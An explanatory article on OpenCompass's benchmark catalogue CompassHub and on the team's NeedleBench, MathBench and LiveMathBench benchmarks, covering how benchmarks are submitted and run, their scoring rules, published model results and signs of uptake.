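# CompassHub and the benchmarks made by the OpenCompass team

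## What is CompassHub, and how does it fit into OpenCompass?

CompassHub is a public website that catalogues benchmarks for large AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions with one point for each correct answer. Researchers give the same tasks to several models and compare the scores. The website belongs to OpenCompass, an open platform for testing models. The team behind the platform, also called OpenCompass, works at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute in China.

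OpenCompass is older than its catalogue, CompassHub. The laboratory launched OpenCompass in July 2023 and released OpenCompass 2.0 on 30 January 2024, according to Liu (2024) in *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning*, a report for the news service Yicai. By then Meta, the American company that makes the Llama models, was recommending four evaluation tools, of which OpenCompass was the only Chinese one.

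With version 2.0, the team divided its work into three parts: CompassKit, a set of tools for running tests; CompassRank, a website of leaderboards that rank models by their scores; and CompassHub, a catalogue of benchmarks. In the introductory file that accompanied the release, OpenCompass described CompassHub as a browser that would make benchmarks quicker to explore and use. The team also invited outside researchers to submit their own benchmarks and offered them more visibility in return. It had tried something similar on 18 August 2023, when it announced an online "dataset card" and welcomed new benchmarks in its news log.

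A catalogue is useful because there are so many benchmarks. A full assessment of one model can take dozens or even hundreds of them, according to *OpenCompass*, the team's technical report (Cao, Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026). They come in different formats, with different ways of scoring an answer. A catalogue helps people find the benchmarks, but they still need the software to run them.

### One benchmark's path through the system

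Suppose some marine scientists write a benchmark called TideBench, with 400 multiple-choice questions about tide tables. One question might be whether the water is rising or falling at 09:00 if high water is at 06:10 and low water is at 12:25. The scientists want other people to find TideBench, run it and publish the results.

Benchmark creators submit a description to get their benchmark into the catalogue. A student's course notes from April 2024, *书生浦语第二期实战营学习笔记(作业)(第七节课)*, include a completed submission. It has fields for the benchmark's name, a short description, its language, the ability it tests (a "dimension" and a "sub-dimension"), a website, a GitHub page, a paper, a release date, a tag and a download address. An optional block holds the name and description in Chinese. An introduction, an account of the data, an example and a citation follow the fields. The student, whose benchmark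 was a small home-made quiz about pets, left the website, GitHub and paper fields blank. The form has no field for scoring code, model scores or any check that the answers are right. Such a description is the creators' own account of their benchmark, and the notes do not show whether the team accepted this one.

The software cannot run TideBench from a description alone, and adding the benchmark to the software does not involve CompassHub. In OpenCompass' *Add a dataset*, a guide for contributors, the team asks for a script that loads the questions into a common format and a configuration file that specifies how to put them to a model and score the replies. If none of the existing scoring methods fits, the contributor writes a new one. The contributor also supplies a download source, then registers the benchmark in an index file with its name, category, paper and configuration path. Registering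 the benchmark adds it to the list of supported datasets in the documentation.

A benchmark can run on OpenCompass without appearing in any public list, as the pet quiz shows. Its author wrote a loading script and a configuration, ran the quiz on the small chat model InternLM2-chat-1.8B, and recorded three correct answers out of eight before turning to the CompassHub form. For informal use, a user can follow OpenCompass' *Custom Dataset Tutorial* to test a model on a plain file of questions without writing a configuration or changing the source code.

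Once the code for TideBench exists, a run has four stages, which Cao and colleagues call configuration, inference, evaluation and visualization:

- **Configuration.** The user names the models, the benchmarks and the settings. The software pairs every model with every benchmark, so five models and ten benchmarks make fifty combinations.
- **Inference.** The software splits the work into small jobs, which a cluster of computers can process in parallel, and collects the models' answers. A chat model normally writes its answer out. For a base model, which has only learned to continue text, the usual method is to compare how probable the model makes each option.
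- **Evaluation.** For TideBench a simple rule is enough: extract the letter of the chosen option and compare it with the key. Open-ended answers may need an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The software can also apply the rule first and pass only the answers marked wrong to the judge, which costs less than judging everything.
- **Visualization.** The software gathers the scores into a summary.

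At this point the scientists have scores only on their own machine, not on a leaderboard. On the software's package page, as of November 2026, OpenCompass asks anyone who wants a model evaluated for the leaderboard to email a link to the model or an address where the team can query it. The page describes no equivalent process for someone who has made a benchmark.

The team decides which tests count toward its rankings, so TideBench could be in the catalogue for years without affecting any of them. The academic leaderboard averages six well-known tests, and another leaderboard uses CompassBench, which the team builds itself. In OpenCompass' *CompassBench 介绍*, an introduction to that test, the team promised to publish the scoring rules and sample data from July 2024. CompassRank has mixed open and proprietary benchmarks since version 2.0, so outsiders cannot fully inspect some of its test material.

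### Listing, supporting, hosting and writing

People often speak of "an OpenCompass benchmark", and the phrase can mean four different things.

| Relation | What the team does | Where to look | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Publishes a description | CompassHub | Whether the software can run the test, and whether the test is any good |
| Supporting | Keeps code that loads and scores the test | The documentation's list of datasets | Who wrote the test |
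| Hosting | Stores a copy of the data for download | The team's Hugging Face page | Who wrote the test, and who uses it |
| Writing | Composes the tasks and the scoring rule | The team's papers and GitHub page | Whether anyone outside the team uses it |

The documentation's list is the easiest of these to confuse with CompassHub, since both are catalogues of benchmarks on an OpenCompass website. The Chinese edition, OpenCompass' *数据集统计*, had 228 rows in July 2026. Each row gives a name, a category, a link to the paper or source and a recommended configuration. The team usually describes the software as having "over 100 datasets". The list's count is higher partly because it gives separate rows to six versions of the programming test HumanEval and to nine parts of the language test SuperGLUE, and enters two names twice.

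This list is more useful for running a test than a catalogue description because each row leads to code, though the code may not run on a given machine. Three programming benchmarks (APPS, TACO and the code-generation part of LiveCodeBench) depend on an add-on that fails with Python 3.11 or later, so OpenCompass tells their users to install Python 3.10. The team also warns in the list's English edition, OpenCompass' *Dataset Statistics*, that the recommended settings can change. Such changes affect the scores because results are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, as Cao and colleagues note. Two scores on the same benchmark from different years may therefore not be comparable unless both reports state the configuration.

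OpenCompass stores files on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data. An undated copy of its page there shows 11 datasets, 8 models and 14 "spaces", which are small web applications such as leaderboards. Some of the datasets are the team's own, including NeedleBench and LiveMathBench. The AIME2025 dataset contains 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. The team packaged these problems but did not write them, and the "opencompass" at the start of the file's name only identifies the account that uploaded it.

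The team's GitHub page is a better guide to which benchmarks the team made. A copy archived on 30 December 2025 lists eight projects under the heading "Benchmarks and Methods", including MathBench for mathematics, T-Eval for tool use, LawBench for legal knowledge and MMBench for models that handle images as well as text. The list is incomplete, since it omits the team's NeedleBench.

### The present state of the catalogue

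OpenCompass still lists CompassHub on its November 2026 package page, which says that CompassHub "provides benchmark navigation" while CompassRank presents the leaderboards. The catalogue got much more space in 2024, when the introductory file gave it a paragraph and an open invitation to contribute. The 2026 page and the technical report by Cao and colleagues both direct readers looking for a dataset to the documentation's list rather than to CompassHub. The page's news items, which run from February 2025 to September 2026, cover new models, datasets and scoring tools, as well as AgentCompass, a separate system for testing AI agents, but none concerns CompassHub. The team has kept the catalogue but has clearly put its recent effort into the software.

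There is no reliable public figure for the number of benchmarks in CompassHub or the number of visitors it gets. The figures that circulate for OpenCompass, "70+ datasets with about 400,000 questions" in early 2024 and "over 100 datasets" today, refer to what the software can run. The team does not appear to publish admission rules for the catalogue, so a reader cannot tell what checks, if any, an entry has passed. The submission form is the best evidence of what an entry contains, but the information about it comes from a single student's notes that are more than two years old.

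CompassHub is easy to confuse with the similarly named BenchHub, a separate project that merges existing benchmarks into one collection and sorts them question by question. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that BenchHub has 54 benchmarks with 839,000 samples in ten languages.

### How to read signs of uptake

Uptake means use by people outside the team. When anyone can download a benchmark and run it privately, nobody can observe its uptake directly, so the only evidence is indirect signs, each of which can mislead.

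Downloads count requests for a file, and many of those requests come from automated runs. For example, the evaluation tool EvalScope uses the team's AIME2025 file for its own version of the test, so one laboratory that repeats the test on fresh machines can add many downloads. In the undated copy of the Hugging Face page, AIME2025 has about 5,290 downloads and NeedleBench has 337. The difference suggests that AIME2025 was used more heavily, but it doesn't show how many people used either benchmark.

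Download counts can also be too low. The company Bud Ecosystem keeps its own copies of data in the OpenCompass format in a 66-item collection called *Bud Eval Datasets*, and downloads from there do not add to the counts on the team's page.

**Stars** are bookmarks that users give to a project on GitHub, and they measure attention. OpenCompass asks for them at the top of its package page as a way to receive release notifications, so some users may have starred it only for that reason. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* recorded 7,554 stars for the OpenCompass software on 28 October 2026, and 3,033 downloads in the previous month from PyPI, the standard repository for Python packages. Stars accumulate over the life of a project, while the download figure covers one month and leaves out everyone who installs the software directly from GitHub. Trendshift's *open-compass/opencompass* put the count at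 about 7,600 stars by 21 November, with 153 new stars in 61 days. These stars are for the software as a whole, so they don't measure interest in CompassHub or in any one benchmark.

**Citations** count the papers that refer to a benchmark's paper, including those that mention it only in passing, such as in a list of earlier tests. Readers have to look for scores in the citing papers to learn whether the researchers ran the benchmark.

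**Inclusion in other software** is stronger evidence, because a programmer outside the team has judged the benchmark worth the work of adding. It does not show that anyone runs the benchmark, though. Automatic counts of inclusion are also unreliable. Ecosyste.ms lists no packages that depend on OpenCompass, yet EvalScope's *Supported Datasets* directs users to OpenCompass as a "backend", the engine that runs the tests, for datasets that EvalScope's own code does not cover.

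**Appearance in model reports**, the documents in which developers describe a new model, comes closest to showing that a benchmark matters to the people who build models. But developers choose which results to publish, and they have a reason to prefer tests on which their model does well. A report may also use the OpenCompass platform without using a benchmark the team made. OpenCompass's 2023 news log recorded that the developers of two Chinese models, Baichuan2 and TigerBot, had adopted OpenCompass for their evaluations, but this referred to the software, which at the time mostly ran tests that other people had written.

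## What does NeedleBench measure in long texts, and who uses it?

OpenCompass researchers and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote NeedleBench to test whether a model can find facts scattered through a long text and draw conclusions from them. Models read text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The context length is the number of tokens a model is given at once. NeedleBench has ready-made settings for context lengths from 4,000 tokens, roughly a magazine article, to a million, roughly several long novels.

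The idea for NeedleBench comes from the "needle in a haystack" test that Greg Kamradt published in 2023. Kamradt placed one sentence, the needle, among unrelated essays and asked the model for the fact it contained. He varied the needle's depth and the length of the text, up to 200,000 tokens, to see where the model stopped finding it. By early 2024 the leading models passed almost perfectly. In *NeedleBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also thought the test too far from real work, where a lawyer reading a case file, for example, has to combine several facts and several legal provisions.

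### The four tasks

Single-needle retrieval closely resembles Kamradt's test. For example, the essays might include the sentence "The harbour master of Port Varrel owns a silver kettle," and the question would be what the harbour master owns. The needles describe things that do not exist, so a model cannot answer from what it learned in training.

In multi-needle retrieval the text contains several such facts at different depths, and the model has to report all of them.

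In multi-needle reasoning, the model must combine two to five needles to answer a question. In the 2024 version, the needles came from R4C, a dataset that gives the reasoning steps for questions in HotpotQA, an older collection based on Wikipedia. Most of the questions need two or three steps.

All three tasks are available in English and Chinese. The English filler text comes from essays by the investor Paul Graham, and the Chinese filler text comes from recent articles on subjects from finance to technology.

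The Ancestral Trace Challenge has no filler. The whole text consists of statements about who is related to whom, and almost every statement matters. A small invented example has four people and three sentences:

> Bertram is Odile's father. Tomas is Ingrid's father. Odile is Tomas's mother.

The task is to find Ingrid's earliest ancestor in the text. Her father is Tomas, his mother is Odile, and Odile's father is Bertram. The text names no parent of Bertram, so he is the answer.

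A model that overlooks the sentence about Odile and Tomas answers "Tomas", and one that overlooks the sentence about Bertram answers "Odile". Both answers are wrong but look plausible, because Tomas and Odile are also ancestors of Ingrid. The order of the sentences makes the task harder, because the last link in the chain comes first in the text.

Errors also add up quickly as chains get longer. If a model handled each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve about 86% of three-link chains but only 38% of 19-link chains. A model can therefore score low on long chains even if it handles most individual links correctly.

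### How the 2024 version kept score

The needle tasks used a generous rule. An answer that contained a keyword from the expected answer got 100 points. Otherwise, the software gave up to 20 points for resemblance:

score = 20 × (1 − *d* / *m*)

Here *d* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other, and *m* is the length of the longer answer. Suppose the expected answer is "silver kettle", the keyword is "silver" and the model outputs "wooden kettle". Five of the 13 characters differ, so this wrong answer scores about 12.3 points. An average below 20 therefore does not prove that a model found anything.

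Single-needle retrieval counted for 40% of the overall score, and the other two needle tasks for 30% each. The Ancestral Trace Challenge had a separate score. It had ten multiple-choice questions for each number of steps from 2 to 19, and each question had four options. The software put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, and the model earned credit only if it chose correctly every time. Random guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts. Each question's weight was proportional to its number of steps.

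### What the first experiments found

Running the needle tasks takes a lot of computing. At the 32,000-token setting, single-needle retrieval alone combines ten depths, eight lengths and ten repetitions, which makes 800 prompts in each language. Li and colleagues therefore ran these tasks mainly on open models, whose files anyone can download. A selection of their results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

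| Model | Context length (tokens) | One needle | Several needles | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 32,000 | 94.0 | 96.2 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 32,000 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| InternLM2-20B-200K | 32,000 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 76.7 | 67.0 |
| InternLM2-20B-200K | 200,000 | 100.0 | 11.3 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Orion-14B-LongChat | 200,000 | 55.5 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 40.8 |
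| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 95.4 | 64.4 | 71.1 | 78.8 |
| GLM4-9B-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 50.8 | 49.3 | 47.5 | 49.4 |

InternLM2-20B-200K found the needle every time when the text contained only one, but scored 13.4 when there were several, which is within the range that wrong answers can earn. Li and colleagues traced the problem to the InternLM2 models' training data, which included so many single-needle tasks that the models often reported one needle and stopped. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops both InternLM and OpenCompass, so the team was reporting a flaw in its own laboratory's product. The result also shows that a perfect score on the single-needle test can mean little once developers train for it.

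The comparison at a million tokens is less reliable than it looks in the table, because one model's low score reflected its response to a single instruction more than its ability to read a text of that length. The standard prompt told models to consider what in the document was most relevant before answering. GLM4-9B-Chat-1M often replied that the document contained nothing relevant, and it scored 11.6 for single needles in English. When the researchers removed that instruction, its results became almost perfect.

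Other models had similar trouble at much shorter lengths. Qwen-72B scored 33.0 on single needles at 4,000 tokens, against 94.1 for the smaller Qwen-14B, because it often responded as if the text held no answer. Mixtral-8x7B sometimes recalled the first needle better when it was asked for more needles. Most models did worse when the question came before the long text than after it. The needle tasks evidently measure how well a model follows instructions as well as how well it retrieves information, and the overall score does not separate the two.

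*LLMs hit a wall when processing complex information from lengthy texts*, The Decoder's news report on the 2024 version, described a "massive gap" between retrieval and reasoning. Mixtral-8x7B fits that description, but Qwen-1.5-72B scored slightly higher on reasoning than on either retrieval task. This may be because some models already knew the Wikipedia facts behind the reasoning questions. Li and colleagues listed this as a limitation because they could not tell whether a model was using the text or its memory.

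The Ancestral Trace Challenge showed the limits of models at the time more clearly. Li and colleagues tested each model in both languages, with four examples in the prompt. In one variant the examples gave only the letter of the correct answer, and in the other they also included the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, averaged 57.6. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 48.3, the best open model, DeepSeek-67B, averaged 44.0, and LLaMA-2-70B averaged 16.6.

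Examples with reasoning usually raised scores. Claude 3 Opus went from 56.8 to 70.2 in English, and GPT-4 Turbo went from 21.7 to 40.3 in Chinese, though it slipped from 66.2 to 65.0 in English.

Almost all the open models fell below 10% accuracy at around 16 steps, where the prompt is only about 1,120 tokens, or two pages of text. Length is very unlikely to explain the drop, because many of the same models found single needles in texts several times as long.

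### Two revisions and a change of subject

That result did not fit well with the title of the July 2024 preprint, which asked whether models can retrieve and reason in a "1 Million Context Window". In May 2025 the team revised the paper and changed those words to "Information-Dense Context". Taolin Zhang and Haodong Duan joined the original four authors. The final version appeared the same year in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with the subtitle "Evaluating LLM Retrieval and Reasoning Across Varying Information Densities".

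In the journal version, Li and colleagues (2025) also changed the tasks, dividing them by information density, meaning how much of the text bears on the question. The information-sparse tasks have a few needles in a lot of filler. The information-dense task is the Ancestral Trace Challenge, which in 2024 was an addition that did not count toward the overall score and is now one of the benchmark's two halves.

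In 2024 the authors also planned to add kinship statements to the reasoning task, because models might answer the existing questions from memory. The journal version describes the whole framework as synthetic, meaning that researchers construct the test material, and criticises tests on real texts because it is hard to rule out a model's prior knowledge. This fits the plan, since the Wikipedia needles had been the main material that was not synthetic.

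According to *Needle In A Haystack Evaluation*, OpenCompass' guide to running the test, version 2 adjusts the data and the details of the tasks. It has its own folder in the software, with a file that compares it with the first version. Anyone quoting a NeedleBench score should say which version produced it.

The journal version also reports tests of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which are reasoning models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Both did well on mathematics benchmarks but poorly on the information-dense tasks, even at fairly short lengths.

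Li and colleagues call one cause "under-thinking," in which a model stops reasoning although the text still holds information it needs. In the family of four, such a model might trace Ingrid's line to Odile and stop there, without using the sentence about Bertram. It can make this mistake even if it could have interpreted that sentence correctly.

Both models date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their results are little help in predicting what a model of late 2026 would score.

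### Does made-up text predict real performance?

Synthetic text is useful because the tester knows where every needle is, can make the text any length, and can be fairly sure that the model has never seen the facts before. If the text were a famous novel or a Wikipedia article, the model might answer correctly from memory.

The simple needle test is only a moderate predictor of performance on real work. In *HELMET*, a benchmark of seven kinds of long-text task, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the rankings of 35 models at 128,000 tokens. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The simple test's correlation with five kinds of realistic task averaged 0.68. The correlation was highest for questions about long documents, at 0.76, and lowest for learning from many examples in the prompt, at 0.44.

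The figures are low because most models either pass the needle test almost perfectly or fail it almost completely, so it cannot rank those in between. Tests with more distracting material separate the models better. One task in RULER, another synthetic benchmark, surrounds the target with similar needles, and it averaged 0.74.

Yen and colleagues recommend a task in which the model answers a question using real passages from a large set of search results. This task averaged 0.78, barely above the 0.77 for their own selection of harder synthetic tasks. Its advantage is large only for some purposes, such as questions about long documents, where it reached 0.92 against 0.82.

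The comparison did not include NeedleBench, so its evidence applies to some NeedleBench tasks more than to others. Single-needle retrieval is nearly the same as the test that averaged 0.68, and in 2024 it had the largest weight in the overall score. Multi-needle retrieval resembles a RULER task that averaged 0.74, in which the model must recover several values. No test in the comparison closely matches the Ancestral Trace Challenge, and how well that challenge predicts real performance remains unknown.

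Li and colleagues worried that models might answer the reasoning needles from memory, because the needles came from HotpotQA, which is based on Wikipedia. In the HELMET comparison, though, HotpotQA scores had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on questions about novels, compared with 0.63 for the simple needle test. Yen and colleagues placed the relevant passages among similar ones picked by a search engine, whereas NeedleBench used unrelated essays. Realistic distractors may matter more than whether the facts are invented.

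A benchmark can also serve both aims. HELMET includes questions about novels with the names replaced, which makes remembering the book less useful but keeps the real plot and prose. Such questions seem a better basis for choosing a model to read long documents. The Ancestral Trace Challenge is more useful for diagnosis, because a developer can lengthen the chain one link at a time and see where a model starts to fail.

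In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) question how hard the tasks in the 2024 version of NeedleBench are. They argue that multi-needle retrieval is not difficult, because a model can treat it as several separate searches. They consider the reasoning task solvable step by step, and liken the Ancestral Trace Challenge to existing tests that follow a chain of references. They also note that none of these tasks requires a model to search by a logical condition or to collect every item that matches a description.

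The results for InternLM2 partly support the criticism. The model failed at multi-needle retrieval because it stopped after one needle, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard the others were to find. The criticism is weaker for long family trees, where even the strongest models of 2024 made many errors.

The two groups have similar views on the remedy. Yu and colleagues found that models that failed at some basic searches succeeded when prompts led them through enough reasoning steps. Under-thinking is the same shortage of steps in models that control when their own reasoning ends.

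### Uptake

OpenCompass's NeedleBench page on Hugging Face has shown 12,339 downloads in a single month. Many of them may come from automated runs, because the current OpenCompass software automatically loads NeedleBench from Hugging Face when someone runs the test. The dataset is in active use, though perhaps by a few heavy users.

With OpenCompass installed, a user can choose a length, a language or a single task with one command, and the software draws charts of the results. This convenience probably helps NeedleBench most among people who already work with OpenCompass.

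The NeedleBench paper has had three titles, so a citation count based on only one will miss some of the papers that cite it. *AgentLongBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with long contexts, cites NeedleBench under its 2024 title. The citation recommended on the Hugging Face page also uses that title, while the guide to running the test gives the one from May 2025.

The 2024 and 2025 scores come from the benchmark's own authors, not from outside developers reporting on their own models.

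NeedleBench also has strong competition from other synthetic tests. *You don't need long context* (November 2026) used Kamradt's original test, all 13 RULER tasks at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, and Counting-Stars, which asks a model to recover 32 numbers scattered through a text in English or Chinese. It also used two tests that are closer to real reading, LongBench v2 (503 multiple-choice questions) and AA-LCR (100 questions about sets of real documents).

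## How do MathBench and LiveMathBench test mathematics, and who uses them?

The OpenCompass team has written two mathematics benchmarks. MathBench, from the first half of 2024, follows the curriculum from arithmetic to college mathematics and tests knowledge of mathematical rules separately from the ability to apply them. LiveMathBench, from December 2024, is much smaller and consists of recent exam and competition problems. The team built it to measure how reliably a model solves the same problem over many attempts.

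### The complaint behind MathBench

When *MathBench* was published, a common measure of mathematical ability was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 elementary-school word problems. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) objected in the paper that GSM8K's single overall score shows only one side of mathematical ability. A model with a low score may not know the theory, or may know it but fail to apply it. They also criticised MATH, a harder set of competition problems, because its difficulty levels depend on annotators' subjective judgement.

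MathBench has five stages and two kinds of question, theory and application. An invented theory question might ask which sign of *b*² − 4*ac* gives a quadratic equation two different real solutions (positive). A matching application question might give a ball's height in metres as 20*t* − 5*t*² and ask for how many seconds it stays above 15 metres (two).

| Stage | Application questions | Theory questions |
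|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 300 | none |
| Primary school | 300 | 317 |
| Middle school | 300 | 509 |
| High school | 300 | 751 |
| College | 300 | 632 |
| Total | 1,500 | 2,209 |

MathBench has 3,709 questions. Above the arithmetic stage, the application questions are split evenly between English and Chinese, while 1,328 of the theory questions are in Chinese and 881 are in English. Each question is labeled with a subject area, such as algebra, and a narrower topic, such as quadratic equations, so developers can look for areas where a model is weak.

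The researchers wrote the theory questions from definitions and corollaries in textbooks and on the internet. Many application questions come from exams, including the American SAT and the Chinese entrance exams for high school, university and postgraduate study. About 19% of all questions come from public datasets, which models may have seen in training.

The true overlap with public data is probably larger. For the primary stage, the researchers had GPT-4 translate GSM8K's test questions into Chinese and then changed the names. They made English variants by changing the numbers. They list both sets as self-collected, though both are adapted from GSM8K, the benchmark they set out to improve on.

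### CircularEval

Most MathBench questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, because some models could not give short, plain answers to open questions. The exceptions are mainly arithmetic questions and primary-school application problems.

For chat models, the multiple-choice questions are scored with CircularEval, a method from the team's image benchmark MMBench. The model gets each four-option question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and must get all four right. NeedleBench's family-tree questions are scored similarly.

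A model that always picks option A would get about a quarter of the questions right under ordinary scoring and none under CircularEval. Random guessing adds almost nothing to a CircularEval score because it succeeds on only one question in 256.

The method also lowers the scores of models that are usually right. If a model chose correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 66% of the questions.

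For base models, the software compares the probabilities of the options instead, and guessing scores 25%. The base version of Qwen-7B scored 36.3 on the college application questions, while the chat version scored 6.0. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the scores can't be compared because they were calculated under different rules.

### What models scored in 2024

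Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested more than 20 models. The table shows selected CircularEval results for chat models, in percent. All columns except the last are for application questions.

| Model | Arithmetic | Primary | Middle | High | College | College theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 87.7 | 76.3 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 42.7 | 43.7 | 77.4 |
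| Qwen1.5-110B | 70.3 | 82.3 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 28.0 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 68.0 | 83.3 | 44.3 | 33.0 | 23.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.7 | 72.3 | 27.3 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 62.0 | 72.7 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 64.6 |

The last two columns are the most relevant to the complaint about single scores. DeepSeek-67B correctly answered 64.6% of the college theory questions but only 12.0% of the college application questions. It was evidently much better at college theory than at applying it, and a single average would have hidden that difference.

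The division between theory and application matters less for ranking models. The researchers found that models strong in theory were generally strong in application too. One exception was Qwen-72B, which beat Llama-3-70B by 10 points on theory but lost to it by almost 7 on application.

The sharp fall between primary and middle school is harder to interpret. Liu, Zheng and colleagues attribute it to more complex problems, but the scoring also changes at that point, from open answers to CircularEval. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 72.3 to 27.3. A model that was right 72.3% of the time at both stages, with independent errors, would show the same drop, since 0.723⁴ is about 0.273. Real errors are not independent, so harder problems very likely explain part of the fall. The decline from middle school to college is better evidence that harder problems lower scores, because CircularEval is used throughout.

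Ordinary accuracy scores would help separate the two effects, but the paper's table of them repeats the CircularEval figures for most of the open models.

Two further experiments looked at why models failed. In a sample of 180 questions, the researchers attributed 49.5% of the errors to missing or mistaken knowledge and 33.4% to faulty reasoning. They then gave Qwen-72B 200 questions along with the relevant textbook facts. Its accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 33.4% when it reasoned step by step, and from 26.6% to 31.3% when it answered directly. Gains that small on 200 questions could be partly chance, and they are smaller than would be expected if missing facts caused half of the errors.

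Access to a code interpreter had a clearer effect. It raised the arithmetic score of a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model from 53.0 to 87.3, but brought no notable gain on college application problems.

### LiveMathBench and repeated attempts

CircularEval tests whether a model keeps its answer when the options are reordered, but not how much the answer depends on chance. Chat models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same problem can get different answers on different runs. MathBench removes this randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word.

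LiveMathBench tests models without turning off the randomness in their output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the benchmark in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* It has 119 problems, each in English and Chinese: 46 from the American Mathematics Competition, 44 from mock versions of China's college entrance exam, 18 from the Chinese mathematical olympiad and 11 from the Putnam competition for university students. They chose recent problems to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. They also removed the options from multiple-choice problems, so a model must produce the answer itself.

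The usual measure for repeated attempts is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. It rewards a model for occasional success. The team's measure, G-Pass@k, is the chance that all *k* are correct. For one problem,

G-Pass@k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where *n* is the number of answers the model produced, *c* is the number of correct ones, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

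Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times and is right 12 times. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the 16 answers, and 495 of them contain only correct answers, so G-Pass@4 is 495/1820, or about 27%. Only one of the 1,820 choices contains no correct answer, so Pass@4 is above 99.9%.

The team also defined a softer version, with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. It counts a draw as a success if at least τ*k* of the answers are correct, with τ*k* rounded up to a whole number:

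G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(*c*, *j*) × C(*n* − *c*, *k* − *j*) / C(*n*, *k*), summed over *j* from τ*k* to *c*

In the example, a threshold of 0.75 requires three correct answers out of four and gives 75.5%, while a threshold of 0.5 gives 97.3%. The summary figure mG-Pass@k averages the results for every requirement stricter than half. Here, the results for three out of four and four out of four average 51.4%.

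G-Pass@k measures how consistently a model solves problems, which average accuracy does not. A model that always solves three quarters of the problems and never solves the rest has the same 75% accuracy as one that solves every problem 12 times out of 16, but their G-Pass@4 scores are 75% and 27%. A user can learn which kinds of problem to trust the first model with, while the second could get any problem wrong.

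Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strict form of the measure has the same formula as pass^k, which other researchers had already proposed for AI agents. The team added the threshold and the average.

### What the repeated attempts showed

The researchers collected 48 answers per problem and computed the scores for draws of 16. The table is a selection, in percent.

| Model | Single answer | At least 1 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
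|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 84.7 | 94.3 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.1 | 91.8 | 69.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7 | 89.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1 | 78.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.8 | 70.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Large | 41.6 | 47.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.0 | 53.3 | 4.5 |

Almost every model scored far lower when all its answers to a problem had to be right than when it was scored on a single answer. GPT-4o's score fell by half, Llama-3.1-8B's by about four fifths, and DeepSeek-R1's by only 14%.

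The order of the models also changes. GPT-4o beat Mistral Large on single answers, but Mistral Large was well ahead when all 16 answers had to be correct. It solved fewer kinds of problem, but more reliably. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also swapped places, though that comparison is less certain because the researchers allowed closed reasoning models 8,192 tokens per answer and open ones 32,768. Some of the failures may be answers that were cut off at the limit.

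Larger models were not more stable. Qwen2.5-72B had an mG-Pass@16 of 37.8, while Qwen2.5-32B, less than half its size, had 38.1. Reasoning models did much better than others, which the researchers suggest is because they go back over their steps and correct mistakes.

When the researchers added test data to the training of a Qwen2.5-7B model, its single-answer score rose but its stability worsened, with the gap between that score and its all-16 score growing from 5 points to between 18 and 26. A large gap may therefore be a sign that a model has memorised questions, though this result comes from one small model.

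Some of the more detailed results rest on very few problems. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 27.3 on the single-answer Putnam problems, which is three out of 11. The benchmark has a hard subset of 45 questions, on which o1-mini got all 16 answers right only 0.5% of the time. The researchers chose those questions partly because o1-mini did badly on them, so its score was bound to be low. The subset is a fairer test of DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used to choose them and still scored only 9.8.

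An outside group, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), had already found the same kind of instability with *MathScape*, a benchmark of photographed school problems. They gave four models 300 problems five times each, and only about a quarter of the problems got five correct answers.

### Who decides whether an answer is right?

Open answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones because a correct answer can take several forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 or a fraction in the typesetting language LaTeX.

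In *MathEval*, a collection of mathematics datasets, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise the fixed rules that many platforms, including OpenCompass and Stanford University's HELM, use to extract and compare answers. They argue that these rules are fragile because a small change in how a model writes its answer can change its score, and that it is impractical to write rules for every pairing of model and dataset. MathEval's 52 models and 22 datasets make 1,144 pairings. They instead had GPT-4 extract each answer and compare it with the key, and used rules only as a fallback.

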